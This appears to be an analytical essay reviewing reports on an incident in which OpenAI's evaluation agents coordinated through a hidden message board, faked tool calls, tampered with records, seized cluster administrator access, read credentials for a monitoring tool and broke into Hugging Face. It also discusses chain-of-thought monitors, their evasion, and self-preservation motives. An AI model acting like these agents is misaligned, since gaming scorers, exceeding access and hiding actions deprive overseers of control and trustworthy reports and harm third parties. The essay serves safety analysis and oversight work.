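Patel also simplifies the account of the third group. He attributes the break-in to a newer and more capable model, "Persistent-Astra", and writes that it found the old message board. OpenAI describes two runs on 19 July and names a different model for only one of them. That model was from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. OpenAI doesn't call it more capable in its technical report. It is reasonable to suppose its agents were the ones Wijk and colleagues noticed on the old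 board, but neither report makes the connection.

Hugging Face had presented its response as a case of open-source AI stopping an AI attack. Comparing the two reports, Patel noticed that the mass stoppage of 12 July had already removed most of the attacking agents before Hugging Face shut out the rest. The company's chief executive replied that its team had not at first considered the problem very critical, and that open-source models had helped to close back doors the surviving agents were still using. Patel added the reply to his essay and kept his conclusion. If he is right, the lockout of 13 July is weak evidence of how well such a group could hold out against determined defenders, because it faced them only after losing its coordinators and many of its members.

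### The afternoon of 19 July

On the morning of 13 July, agents running on IM1 regained administrator rights over the package server, a week after OpenAI had rebuilt it to keep them out. The detailed timeline in OpenAI's technical report then has no entry for six days. OpenAI says in its summary post that agents turned to its internal networks again between 13 and 19 July, but doesn't explain in either document what they did there before the last day.

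The account of 19 July is much fuller. At 12:03 UTC a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving the package server. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Most of the serious damage in OpenAI's timeline happened between those times. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. By 16:00 they controlled one of the physical or virtual machines that the package server ran on. They then gained administrator access to the whole cluster, the group of connected machines that supported the agents' virtual computers. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of this infrastructure to the internet.

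By 17:00 agents controlled the points through which other agents connected to their ExploitGym tasks. The second group had spent days trying to take control of the test's targets, without success. At 17:34 an agent captured a flag, which OpenAI's timeline lists as a solution to the intended challenge. The capture is the timeline's last entry before the shutdown began three minutes later.

In the first hours of 20 July, staff terminated six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. They wiped the machines they knew to be compromised, removed "known footholds" and began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using IM1's family of models was shut down. They then found another version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut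 it down on 29 July. Nothing suggests that agents had started this version, but OpenAI had been wrong for six days about which versions of its most troublesome model were running.

### Consistent with the evidence, or supported by it?

Patel's central claim was that it is "totally consistent with public evidence" that agents set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July. He added that they might even have copied out their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with suitable computers could use to run it. He argued that the agents had built a fleet at Hugging Face that restarted itself across eleven machines, and could presumably have done the same at OpenAI. He doubted that they had, because "we'd see the fires from space by now".

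Evidence is consistent with a hypothesis if it doesn't rule the hypothesis out. This is an easy test to pass. The public evidence is also consistent with no rogue deployment at OpenAI, or with one at a company nobody has looked into. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For evidence E and hypothesis H, this means P(E | H) must be greater than P(E | not H). The ratio of the two is the factor by which E should change the odds of H.

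The outside investigators did not study the period after 13 July, so they would have reported nothing about a rogue deployment in that period whether or not one existed. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and their silence is not evidence for or against a deployment.

Learning that the agents had administrator access should raise the probability of a deployment somewhat, because agents that control a cluster are better placed to set one up. How much it should rise depends on what the cluster could do. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon replied to Patel that the virtual machines the agents took over were separate from the clusters of GPUs (the specialized processors that run AI models) that had access to the weights. An agent needs both, because the model produces its reasoning on the GPUs and its commands run on a virtual machine. Agents that control only the virtual machines can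 interfere with other agents' work, but they can't start new copies of themselves there.

Patel deferred to Roon on the details and seems to have narrowed his argument as a result. The essay, as Platformer quoted it, said the agents seemed to have had "the necessary access and capability", but it now mentions only capability. Roon's reply doesn't rule out every route, though. Some of the 956 secrets might have given agents a way to reach the GPU clusters or to send requests to a model without approval. OpenAI has not published a full list of what the secrets unlocked, and its technical report doesn't discuss whether agents tried to start copies of themselves or take their own weights.

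The agents made enough noise on 19 July to set off an alert, and at least one was still working on its test when the shutdown began. Both facts count against a lasting deployment, because agents that already had one would have had less reason to take such risks, although a quieter group could have existed alongside these. OpenAI's cleanup and its search of its own records also make a surviving deployment less likely. They would be more reassuring if someone independent had checked them. CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was working for the lawyers advising OpenAI.

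Patel's own reason for doubt is weaker. A deployment as reckless as the July agents might well have been noticed by now, but Cotra was worried about one that stays hidden, which wouldn't cause visible trouble. A lasting deployment still looks unlikely, mainly because of what the agents were doing on 19 July and the separation that Roon described. An outsider with access to OpenAI's records of GPU use and outgoing data for that week could probably say more.

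Patel has a stronger case when he complains that the public has to learn such things from a reply on Twitter, and later events supported him. The Next Web pointed out in September that OpenAI's monitoring had not uncovered the agents' posts on the German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

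### What three people could see in six days

The outside investigation began as a two-day visit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July and initially had about 80 transcripts. OpenAI gave them about 200 more and, only late on the last day, the full contents of the message board. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. After they worked out that they still had records of only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI invited them a third time, for 15 and 16 August, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts. Without the last two visits, they would have missed the faked tool calls. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back, since it could have stopped after the first visit.

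The seven questions in the agreement with OpenAI covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. METR had published a list in July of what such an investigation should find out, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined three of its items: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things under other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. They also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the company's plans to prevent another.

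OpenAI ended the period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That cutoff makes sense for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But the parties agreed on the scope on 29 July, ten days after agents took over the cluster at OpenAI, so the company knew that the scope would exclude a more serious compromise of its own systems.

The missing week also casts some doubt on the evidence from the week the investigators did study. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that probably would have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that any had done so, because they had seen agents try and fail, and could think of little reason for agents to do it. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they couldn't check this, or rule out that agents had by then found a way to alter the records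 of their earlier actions.

The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems for it, and it could not run IM1. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol left a large amount of data out of one early chart and in another case invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

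Wijk and colleagues found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They worried that this made their report too lenient about the agents' deceptions and led it to exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The second worry applies directly to Patel, whose story of leaders, successors and research programs depends on material that Sol selected. The totals for messages and signatures are more trustworthy because they come mostly from searching for fixed patterns in the text.

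Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor drew a wider conclusion. People who worry less about rogue AI often reply that humanity will have plenty of AI on its side, and Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that this idea had just fallen short in a real-world test. That conclusion is too strong, because the investigation tested whether a model could explain an attack it had taken part in, after the attack was over. It didn't test whether AI can stop an attack, and the investigators said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. But Cotra's worry about telling sabotage from sloppiness would also apply during an attack.

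### Was it independent?

The New York Times covered the restrictions in a story headlined *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*. The AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, reproduced a passage on its website in which its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021, compared AI companies with the nuclear and aviation industries. She said that those industries also care about their intellectual property, but outsiders still get access to their systems. The comparison fits this case because intellectual property was the stated reason for many of the redactions in the METR and Redwood report. For example, OpenAI allowed the team to publish only thirty passages of raw chain of thought, although the team's private report had contained more than a hundred. The others are paraphrased or omitted. The main difference is that inspectors in the nuclear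 and aviation industries usually have legal authority, whereas METR and Redwood took part by invitation.

Some readers went further and argued that nobody should call the report independent. OpenAI controlled the data, the scope and the redactions, and it could decline to invite the same people next time. The investigators took no payment, but that doesn't resolve the objection, since their access was worth more to them than a fee.

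Wijk and colleagues wrote at the start of their report that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those redactions concerns how IM1 was trained and used, which is a substantial omission from a study of its behavior. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the authors changed the structure, emphasis and tone in some places in response. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims.

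The report's content is the best evidence of its independence. It contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, documented the faked tool calls and identified the check missing from OpenAI's scorer. A company with full editorial control would have been tempted to soften all three. So the criticism applies more to the choice of questions than to the answers. A statement about redactions covers only what OpenAI removed from the text, so it doesn't cover the break-in of 19 July, which the report was never going to include.

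### The story Patel had not believed

A couple of weeks before his essay, Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators. Greenblatt described how people might lose control to AI systems that had learned to cheat for reward, and Patel spent much of the conversation explaining why he found this implausible. Patel later learned that they had recorded the interview in the middle of the investigation. Greenblatt already knew of real counterexamples to Patel's objections but could not mention them.

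Patel listed the objections at the end of his essay. He had doubted that an AI would start an elaborate conspiracy just to pass an evaluation. The July agents did so even though they already had the answers. He had also asked why other agents would join. The agents had different tasks but assumed the same scorer would judge them all, so a general way to fool it would have helped every one of them. He had expected at least some agents to tell a human, but none did.

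Patel's last objection holds up better. He had thought it would be very hard to sustain a secret organization inside an AI company without people or other AIs noticing and shutting it down. The first message board lasted more than seven weeks, though some staff had seen signs of it. But an outage led to the end of the first group, an unexplained mass stoppage crippled the second, and a security alert ended the third within a week. None of the three had to survive a search by people who knew what to look for.

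Patel's objections were good questions about motive, but he wrongly treated the lack of an obvious answer as a sign that there was none. Training that rewards persistence and cooperation, combined with a test that many agents could not pass honestly, explained most of what he asked about, and OpenAI knew about both the training and the test before July. Still, strangeness is not a reason to take a scenario more seriously. People remember the odd prediction that came true and forget the many that didn't, and each further detail makes a story less probable. Zvi Mowshowitz came close to the opposite view in a remark that Platformer quoted, that readers would have dismissed the July events as too on the nose if someone had posted them as fiction.

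It also matters when Greenblatt worked out his story, which Patel doesn't say. If Greenblatt had it before he saw the transcripts, he successfully predicted at least the conspiracy, which is some reason to trust the same reasoning about what comes next. If the transcripts shaped his story, the resemblance is much weaker evidence. Listeners to the interview were in a worse position than either man. They heard a skeptic raise strong-sounding objections to a guest who had seen evidence against them but had to keep it confidential.

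## Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's report: ignored warnings and a plan aimed at symptoms

Patel complained that outsiders had seen too little, but Zvi Mowshowitz was more troubled by what OpenAI's own staff had seen weeks before the attack and allowed to continue. Mowshowitz, a former trader, writes a detailed AI newsletter with a long weekly roundup and separate posts on major events. He had followed the hack since July. On 28 August he went through OpenAI's technical report section by section, leaving the METR and Redwood report for the next day.

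Mowshowitz found the technical report corporate and short on new information. He objected that it gave almost none of the agents' reasoning in their own words, and none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. That is true of the technical report, though OpenAI's summary post of the same day quotes the agents repeatedly. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its own handling of such incidents separately. Readers therefore had to work out from a few sentences why nobody had stopped the agents earlier, the question he cared about most.

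### What staff saw in May and June

OpenAI says staff saw the message board twice before the 4 July outage. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using it and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something was systematically probing machines on the research network. The staff on call traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server both as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

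Mowshowitz considers this by far the worst failure in the affair. He could imagine a company failing to notice that its agents were talking to each other, but he could not imagine one noticing and carrying on. He called it "a complete and utter failure of security and security culture".

After OpenAI's talk on the hack at the Black Hat security conference, he had believed that the company knew about the agents' communication when it restarted the tests on 7 July. He changed his mind when Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that it had not known. The technical report suggests that both were partly right, because some staff knew about the board but the people handling the incident in July apparently did not.

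Mowshowitz has the dates right, but his claim that the staff never passed the information on goes further than the evidence. OpenAI wrote only that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Perhaps nobody told those leaders, but someone may also have recorded it in a log that they never connected with the outage, or told them in terms that made it sound trivial. The summary post is closer to his version, because in it OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs and escalated them. Only eight days passed between the alert of 27 June and the incident of 5 July, a short time for a company to lose track of such a finding.

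The two missed chances had different consequences. IM1 was in training while the first message board existed, so an investigation in late May might have kept the model from learning to use one. The run that staff looked at on 27 June was an evaluation, so stopping it would not have undone any training, but it could have alerted the leaders that agents were sharing their discoveries.

Without that knowledge, OpenAI treated the outage as a fault in one server. It took away the agents' shared login credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing, without changing what the agents were trying to do. Mowshowitz was amazed that nobody seemed to ask how so many separate agents had learned the same trick. OpenAI's timeline lists three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on 6 July, less than twelve hours after it came online. All three failed, but agents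 got through by 8 July.

Mowshowitz also attached significance to a one-word difference between OpenAI's summary post and its technical report. OpenAI wrote in the post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the report it wrote "could". He quotes both correctly, and only "should" admits a mistake. But outside lawyers were helping to run OpenAI's response, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that same week, so careful wording in the formal document is unsurprising. OpenAI made the stronger admission publicly on the same day, so the weaker wording is poor evidence that it denies the mistake.

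More usefully, Mowshowitz suggested that staff made the mistake because they judged the warning signs by how much harm the agents had done so far, when they should have asked what the signs meant about the models. By 27 June the agents had caused little visible damage, so an engineer who looked only at damage could reasonably have let the run continue. But the supposedly isolated agents were organizing themselves, which meant that a basic assumption of the test was false.

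Pressure to ship products may have contributed. Current and former employees had told Wired that competition to release them made it hard to give safety, security and alignment enough priority. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, publicly agreed that the company needed to change its culture as well as fix particular problems.

### Were the causes a coincidence?

OpenAI attributed the agents' behavior to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Mowshowitz accepts that this particular combination is unlikely now, but he doesn't expect it to stay unlikely, and he denies that it arose by chance.

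Mowshowitz argues that developers will always have some impossible tasks in their training and evaluation sets, because they make mistakes and because tasks that once worked may stop working. Developers also make models persistent on purpose, and a persistent model with an impossible task will eventually explore its surroundings. He sees the messages as the only unusual factor, and thinks they followed from the impossible tasks and the persistence, given poor security and models already inclined to cheat.

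The difference affects estimates of how often something similar will happen. If three conditions A, B and C are independent, the chance of all three is P(A) × P(B) × P(C). For illustration, if each has a one in ten chance, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. If each condition makes the next more likely, the formula is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). With the same one in ten chance of an impossible task and an even chance of each further step, the result is one in forty. Nobody knows the real numbers, but OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks and more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board, so the conditions were not independent.

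OpenAI's technical report also describes cases unrelated to hacking tests. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access and couldn't open the documents. It tried to get online through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on its machine and changed the time. It received a reward for this, which made similar behavior more likely.

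OpenAI said it tries to fix faulty tasks, but that unreliable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of training make it hard to guarantee that each one has a legitimate solution. OpenAI thereby concedes most of what Mowshowitz's argument requires. If such errors are a normal part of training, the first of the three conditions is common, and only the severity of the July attack was rare.

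Mowshowitz concludes that an alignment plan "must survive continuous prosaic errors, or you have no plan". Prosaic errors are ordinary ones, such as a missing file, a grader that rewards the wrong thing or a permission that someone forgot to remove. Developers can reduce these errors, and he thinks they should try hard to, but they will never eliminate them, so a method that produces well-behaved models only when every task is sound will fail. He wants training that makes a model likely to recover after learning something bad from one broken task, instead of carrying the lesson into the next task and building on it.

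The test is reasonable, but Mowshowitz doesn't say what counts as surviving. OpenAI could reply that it plans to survive errors through several layers of protection. If training goes wrong, a monitor may catch the agent, and if the monitor fails, the sandbox may hold. In its technical report, OpenAI calls for overlapping controls that work independently. On this view, the events of July showed that several layers were weak or missing, and more engineering can fix them.

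Mowshowitz wants those layers too, but sees them as ways to limit the damage once alignment has failed. He expects a capable enough model to get past them eventually, because it will look for their weak points. Layers are much less independent when the same agent can attack all of them. There is some evidence for this from 19 July, when agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used the credentials to interfere with it.

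### What he liked in the plan

OpenAI's plan has four parts: more secure research infrastructure, wider monitoring of chains of thought, better alignment training and a clearer process for responding to incidents. Mowshowitz approved of almost every item. He thought the alignment measures were close to the best anyone could realistically expect from OpenAI, given how it sees the problem.

On security, OpenAI is cutting high-risk work off from the internet, running untrusted code in stronger sandboxes and using its own models to look for weaknesses. Mowshowitz was most pleased with a tool for stopping evaluations quickly. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls had blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found another way. Mowshowitz inferred that OpenAI had come to regard failed break-outs as normal. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone saw the blocked attempt, but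 it is now adding alerts for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The new incident process directly addresses the failure of 27 June. OpenAI is writing down what behavior staff must report and to whom, who must respond, and who can stop a run. The list of behavior to report includes unauthorized coordination between agents, even if it has done no damage. Mowshowitz mainly reacted with disbelief that OpenAI had not been doing this already. OpenAI did have a response plan for AI safety incidents, but the plan evidently didn't cover what an on-call engineer should do about a message board.

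The alignment part covers several stages of training. OpenAI will add material about safe behavior to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. During reinforcement learning, additional graders will check how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. OpenAI will also set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run, and test models it never intends to release. Mowshowitz praised all of these measures. He also praised plans to search for kinds of misalignment that existing tests miss and to train models to be more honest about what they have done.

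He nevertheless thinks the whole approach is doomed. OpenAI set out to prevent similar incidents, which he considers the wrong goal. He compares this to seeing a house burn down on one street and responding with excellent fire defenses for that street, though he adds that OpenAI is too smart to make this mistake in its crudest form.

### Why he thinks correcting behaviors cannot scale

Mowshowitz's objection concerns what happens after a developer finds a bad behavior and trains against it. The model learns that this behavior, in similar circumstances, lowers its score. It may learn a general reluctance to cheat, or only to avoid one kind of cheating, or to avoid cheating where a grader is likely to notice. All three produce the same good results on the cases the developer checks.

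Patching individual behaviors may be good enough for a weak model, which finds few ways to cheat, most of which people can fix. A stronger model finds more, including some its developer has never thought of, and longer tasks give it more opportunities, while the corrections always reflect past incidents. Mowshowitz also worries that a long series of corrections teaches a model to treat its developer as an opponent.

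OpenAI noted that shortcuts can be exactly what it wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to draw the line between cheating and efficiency in training. Mowshowitz agrees that some cases will always be doubtful, but points out that the July cases were not, since the agents wrote in their chains of thought that they were cheating. He considers the attempt to cheat an alignment failure, even when a patch stops it from working.

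He is partly unfair to OpenAI here. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary post that future incidents may not resemble this one, and said its priority was general techniques that work against unforeseen kinds of misalignment. Mowshowitz mentions this but gives it little weight. That is partly justified, because the specific measures closely follow the July incident. OpenAI is training models to stop when a task is broken, to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents, and to keep to their original task when they come across exposed credentials or persuasive peers. It describes these measures in some detail and says much less about the general techniques.

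How far such training carries over is an empirical question. A model that learns to stop and report a broken spreadsheet may also stop when it encounters a broken hacking test, and possibly when its instructions conflict in a way no one anticipated. Mowshowitz expects the training to stop carrying over as models become more capable. He gives reasons but no measurements, and he wrote that he was not trying to persuade anyone of this in that post.

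### Monitoring and hidden reasoning

His worry about monitoring is more specific. OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the chains of thought in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a lot for a company short of chips.

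OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote their plans down openly. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the investigation by looking for the kinds of behavior it already knew had occurred, and it doesn't say how much the deployed system benefits from this hindsight. An alert alone would also not have been enough. On 27 June a tool raised one, staff interpreted it correctly, and the run continued. The rule about pausing within 30 minutes may therefore matter more than the monitors, because it would have required staff to pause the run.

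Mowshowitz supports monitoring and thinks OpenAI did far too little of it before July. Like Cotra, he fears that penalties based on the monitors would teach models to conceal their cheating. If a developer penalizes a model for cheating that it described in its chain of thought, the model can stop describing it, and the developer loses its best way of detecting the cheating.

He had made this argument before the hack, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. He warned against ever training a model to suppress unwanted behavior in its chain of thought or internal states. Such training can help for a while, but the rewards still encourage the same behavior.

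OpenAI could create this pressure without intending to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, asked the company what happens when a monitor catches an agent during training. If OpenAI stops that agent and continues training on the others, the agents that fooled the monitor remain in the data. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company still had many details to work out and was trying to be careful about this kind of problem.

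A monitor that only alerts people puts much less pressure on a model than one that helps to set its reward, and Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had designed its system mainly as an alarm. But the plan also includes new graders that discourage unsafe behavior during training. The model's chain of thought may remain informative if these graders judge only its actions, but his warning applies in full if they also read its reasoning. OpenAI's technical report doesn't specify whether they will.

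### Roon's view and the hundredfold drop

Mowshowitz's usual opponent in this argument is Roon, the OpenAI researcher who had corrected Patel about the GPU clusters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a roundup of reactions to the hack, Roon's popularity on Twitter has made him an extremely unofficial representative of OpenAI. He describes the company's practical outlook more clearly than its official documents do.

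Roon holds that today's alignment problems come mostly from ordinary faults and have little to do with high-minded philosophical questions. He wrote that outsiders assume thinking about alignment is the hard part and setting up millions of tasks and virtual machines correctly is the easy part, when the opposite is nearly true. (He said he had made up the figure of millions.) Mowshowitz asked whether a good method shouldn't work even when many of the tasks are wrong. In the same exchange, Roon conceded that both problems were hard, but insisted that even common-sense alignment is difficult in practice.

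Roon agrees with Mowshowitz that monitoring will not be enough. Monitors break down, people get tired of false alarms, and a future model might collude with the model that is supposed to watch it. He wrote that in the end, only actually aligning the models will work. The two disagree about whether the ordinary faults caused the misalignment, in which case fixing most of them should remove most of it, or merely gave misaligned models an opportunity, in which case the models will find others.

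OpenAI's best evidence for the first view is an experiment it ran after the hack. It measured how often a model taking ExploitGym attacked systems outside its task, first with the simple instructions researchers use and then with the instructions and software that surround the model in a commercial product. OpenAI says the rate "can drop" by a factor of more than 100 in the commercial setup, which suggests a best case, and it gives no average. The technical report names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary.

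Even so, a drop of that size is important. The product's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, and it apparently follows them. That would be surprising if it tried to break out regardless of its instructions. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested.

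Mowshowitz accepted the finding but was unimpressed. He thought hacking would make much less sense to a model in that setting, and considered the result the minimum any company should meet. He suspected OpenAI of confusing suppressing misaligned behavior with reducing misalignment. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because it compares the same model under different instructions. Whatever made the model willing to attack outside systems in the first setting was still there in the second.

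A hundredfold drop in individual attempts could mean a much larger drop in coordinated attacks, or a smaller drop in the harm that one capable agent can do, but the experiment measured neither. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and one percent of that is seven. The attack depended on hundreds of agents finding each other, so seven might never have formed a group. They could still do serious harm if one of them found a way in.

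Besides writing a plan, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment. Mowshowitz welcomed this as a real and expensive step. The delay gives the company more time to find out whether his criticism of its method is right, though it doesn't address that criticism.

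### Rules or character

Mowshowitz prefers the approach of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and he calls the company's approach deontological, meaning that it judges actions by rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models on what it calls a constitution, which describes the values and character they should have and explains why. Mowshowitz compares this to virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person is like.

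An impossible task shows the appeal of good character. A model trained on rules will stop if someone anticipated the situation and training covered it. A model that cares about honesty might report the problem even without a rule, because faking a solution would be dishonest. Mowshowitz hopes that good character can also be "antifragile", or strengthened by stress, so that a model would help correct what it learned from a badly designed task. He claims only that this might work if Anthropic also gets the ordinary engineering right.

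The two companies differ less in practice. OpenAI's plan includes teaching models about values, and some July agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical, so OpenAI's training had given at least a few of them something like a general scruple. Anthropic's better philosophy of training did not protect it from the errors Mowshowitz expects everywhere. It disclosed after the hack that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, and Mowshowitz noted that it once had to rewind the training of its Mythos model because of a bad alignment mistake.

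### How his prediction could be tested

OpenAI announced Astra, its next model, in early September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the next day, Brockman and his interviewer debated whether the company had taken security seriously before the hack. Mowshowitz had written that OpenAI's approach could perhaps muddle through in the short term, but he expects it to break down as models become more capable, so even a well-behaved Astra would not refute him.

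This makes his prediction hard to test, because good results now are weak evidence against it. A fairer test would be to train a model against some kinds of cheating and measure how often it commits the kinds left out of training. If the rates of both kinds fell together as models became stronger, Mowshowitz would have to explain why he still expects a breakdown.

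## Zvi Mowshowitz on the agents' motives and what should be done

Mowshowitz's first reaction to the METR and Redwood report was "Holy shit". He had learned little about what the agents were thinking from OpenAI's technical report, whereas the METR and Redwood report quoted them at length. He devoted a post to it on 29 August. Soon afterwards he wrote another post on how the rest of the world had reacted, which included most of his views on the agents' motives and what companies and governments should do.

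The people involved astonished Mowshowitz as much as the agents did. In a remark Platformer quoted, he said that if the story had been fiction, the humans in it would have been "too blind and stupid" to be believed.

The agents' reasoning mattered to Mowshowitz because it ruled out some innocent explanations, such as an agent misreading its task and thinking the company it broke into was part of the exercise. METR (2026) published the reasoning of agents that recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Mowshowitz also stressed that the investigators had found no instruction to get a solution by any means. He saw the root cause as reinforcement learning, which had rewarded earlier agents for cheating.

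He could draw such conclusions only because he could read the agents' reasoning. They wrote in a compact, peculiar style that he found easy to follow and rather enjoyed. Like Cotra, he worries that later models will switch to "neuralese", machine reasoning that people can't understand.

### Survival or the scorer

Nobody disputes that the agents wanted to get past the scorer. John Wittle, another commentator, argued that they wanted this to make sure their weights survived, since a developer is more likely to keep a model that does well. Mowshowitz instead thought the chance that the scorer could be fooled was enough to explain the agents' behavior, because training had taught them to pursue a passing result. He still considered Wittle's reading worth taking seriously, and scarier than his own in many contexts.

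Much of the evidence fits both readings. According to Redwood Research, the agents' large collective projects aimed at a general-purpose way to fool or tamper with the scorer. Both an agent that cared only about its score and one that needed a good score to survive would want that. The agents also mistakenly feared that the scorer would fail obvious cheats, a fear that Redwood Research traced to the paper describing ExploitGym. Either kind of agent would have had reason to worry about this.

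Mowshowitz noted that the agents apparently never considered copying their weights to a computer outside OpenAI. He took this as a sign that escape would not have served whatever goal they had. This is evidence against a simple wish to go on existing somewhere, but weaker evidence against a wish to remain the model that OpenAI keeps and develops, because a stolen copy on a rented server would not achieve that. Mowshowitz made the same point when he wrote that escape might not bring the kind of survival a model wanted.

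Cotra described on her blog Planned Obsolescence how some agents gave up their own runs to help others. This fits Wittle's view, because an agent that cares only about its own score should not sacrifice it, whereas one that cares about its weights might, since hundreds of other agents ran on the same weights. But OpenAI had also trained these models to cooperate, and many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, which could also explain their behavior. It would be more informative to know whether agents running on IM1 were as willing to help agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol as they were to help each other, because a wish to preserve IM1's weights gives no direct reason to help a different model. That comparison would only work if the agents could tell which model they were dealing with, and they may not have been able to.

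The best available evidence is probably what the agents wrote. They discussed their cheating openly and at length, and when they gave a reason for tampering with their records, it was to get past the scorer. If fear of deletion or retraining had driven them, it should have come up often in such open reasoning. Mowshowitz's explanation is therefore the better one given what the investigators published, and it also assumes less. But a chain of thought doesn't have to include everything that influences a model, and training could produce a habit of self-protection that the model never puts into words.

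An experiment could better separate the two explanations. Researchers could give a model impossible tasks, telling some agents that the developer will keep the model and others that the developer will retire it, regardless of its score. Cheating should fall in both groups if the motive is survival, since the score no longer affects whether the model is kept, but should stay about the same if the motive is the score itself. Telling the agents that the scorer accepts any correct flag would not test this, because neither motive would then give them a reason to tamper with anything.

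Such an experiment works only if the model believes what it reads and doesn't behave well merely because it suspects a test. These conditions may be getting harder to meet, so the July agents may turn out to be easier to study than any of their successors. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Mowshowitz judged it much better aligned than Sol in everyday use. But he concluded that Astra refrains from cheating when it expects to be caught, and that its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor.

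The two motives call for different precautions. An agent that wants to pass a test has no reason to care about the test after its run ends. Its developer can repair the task, fix the scorer or give credit for reporting that the task is broken. A model that wants to survive has that motive in every task, including safety tests. It has a reason to hide its faults from its developer and to resist retraining, and it may see the people investigating it as a threat. Still, Mowshowitz does not find his own explanation reassuring, because developers give models goals in nearly everything they do. If agents broke into another company to get an ordinary test score, many other assigned goals might lead them to do the same.

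### Discard what the message board trained

Mowshowitz's most drastic proposal, made before either report came out, is that OpenAI should discard every model that trained while the message board was active and go back to weights saved earlier. In *What Happened*, he wrote of the restart after the July outage that it was "utterly insane" to let such models continue training. Agents had been swapping ways to cheat, and training had rewarded some of the cheating. He called the run irrevocably "poisoned", the agents' own word for a spoiled attempt.

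The alternative to restoring older weights would be to train the bad habits out, which Mowshowitz could hardly recommend given his view that correcting individual behaviors teaches models to hide them. A developer can restore older weights without knowing everything the model learned from the board, as long as it knows when the exposure began.

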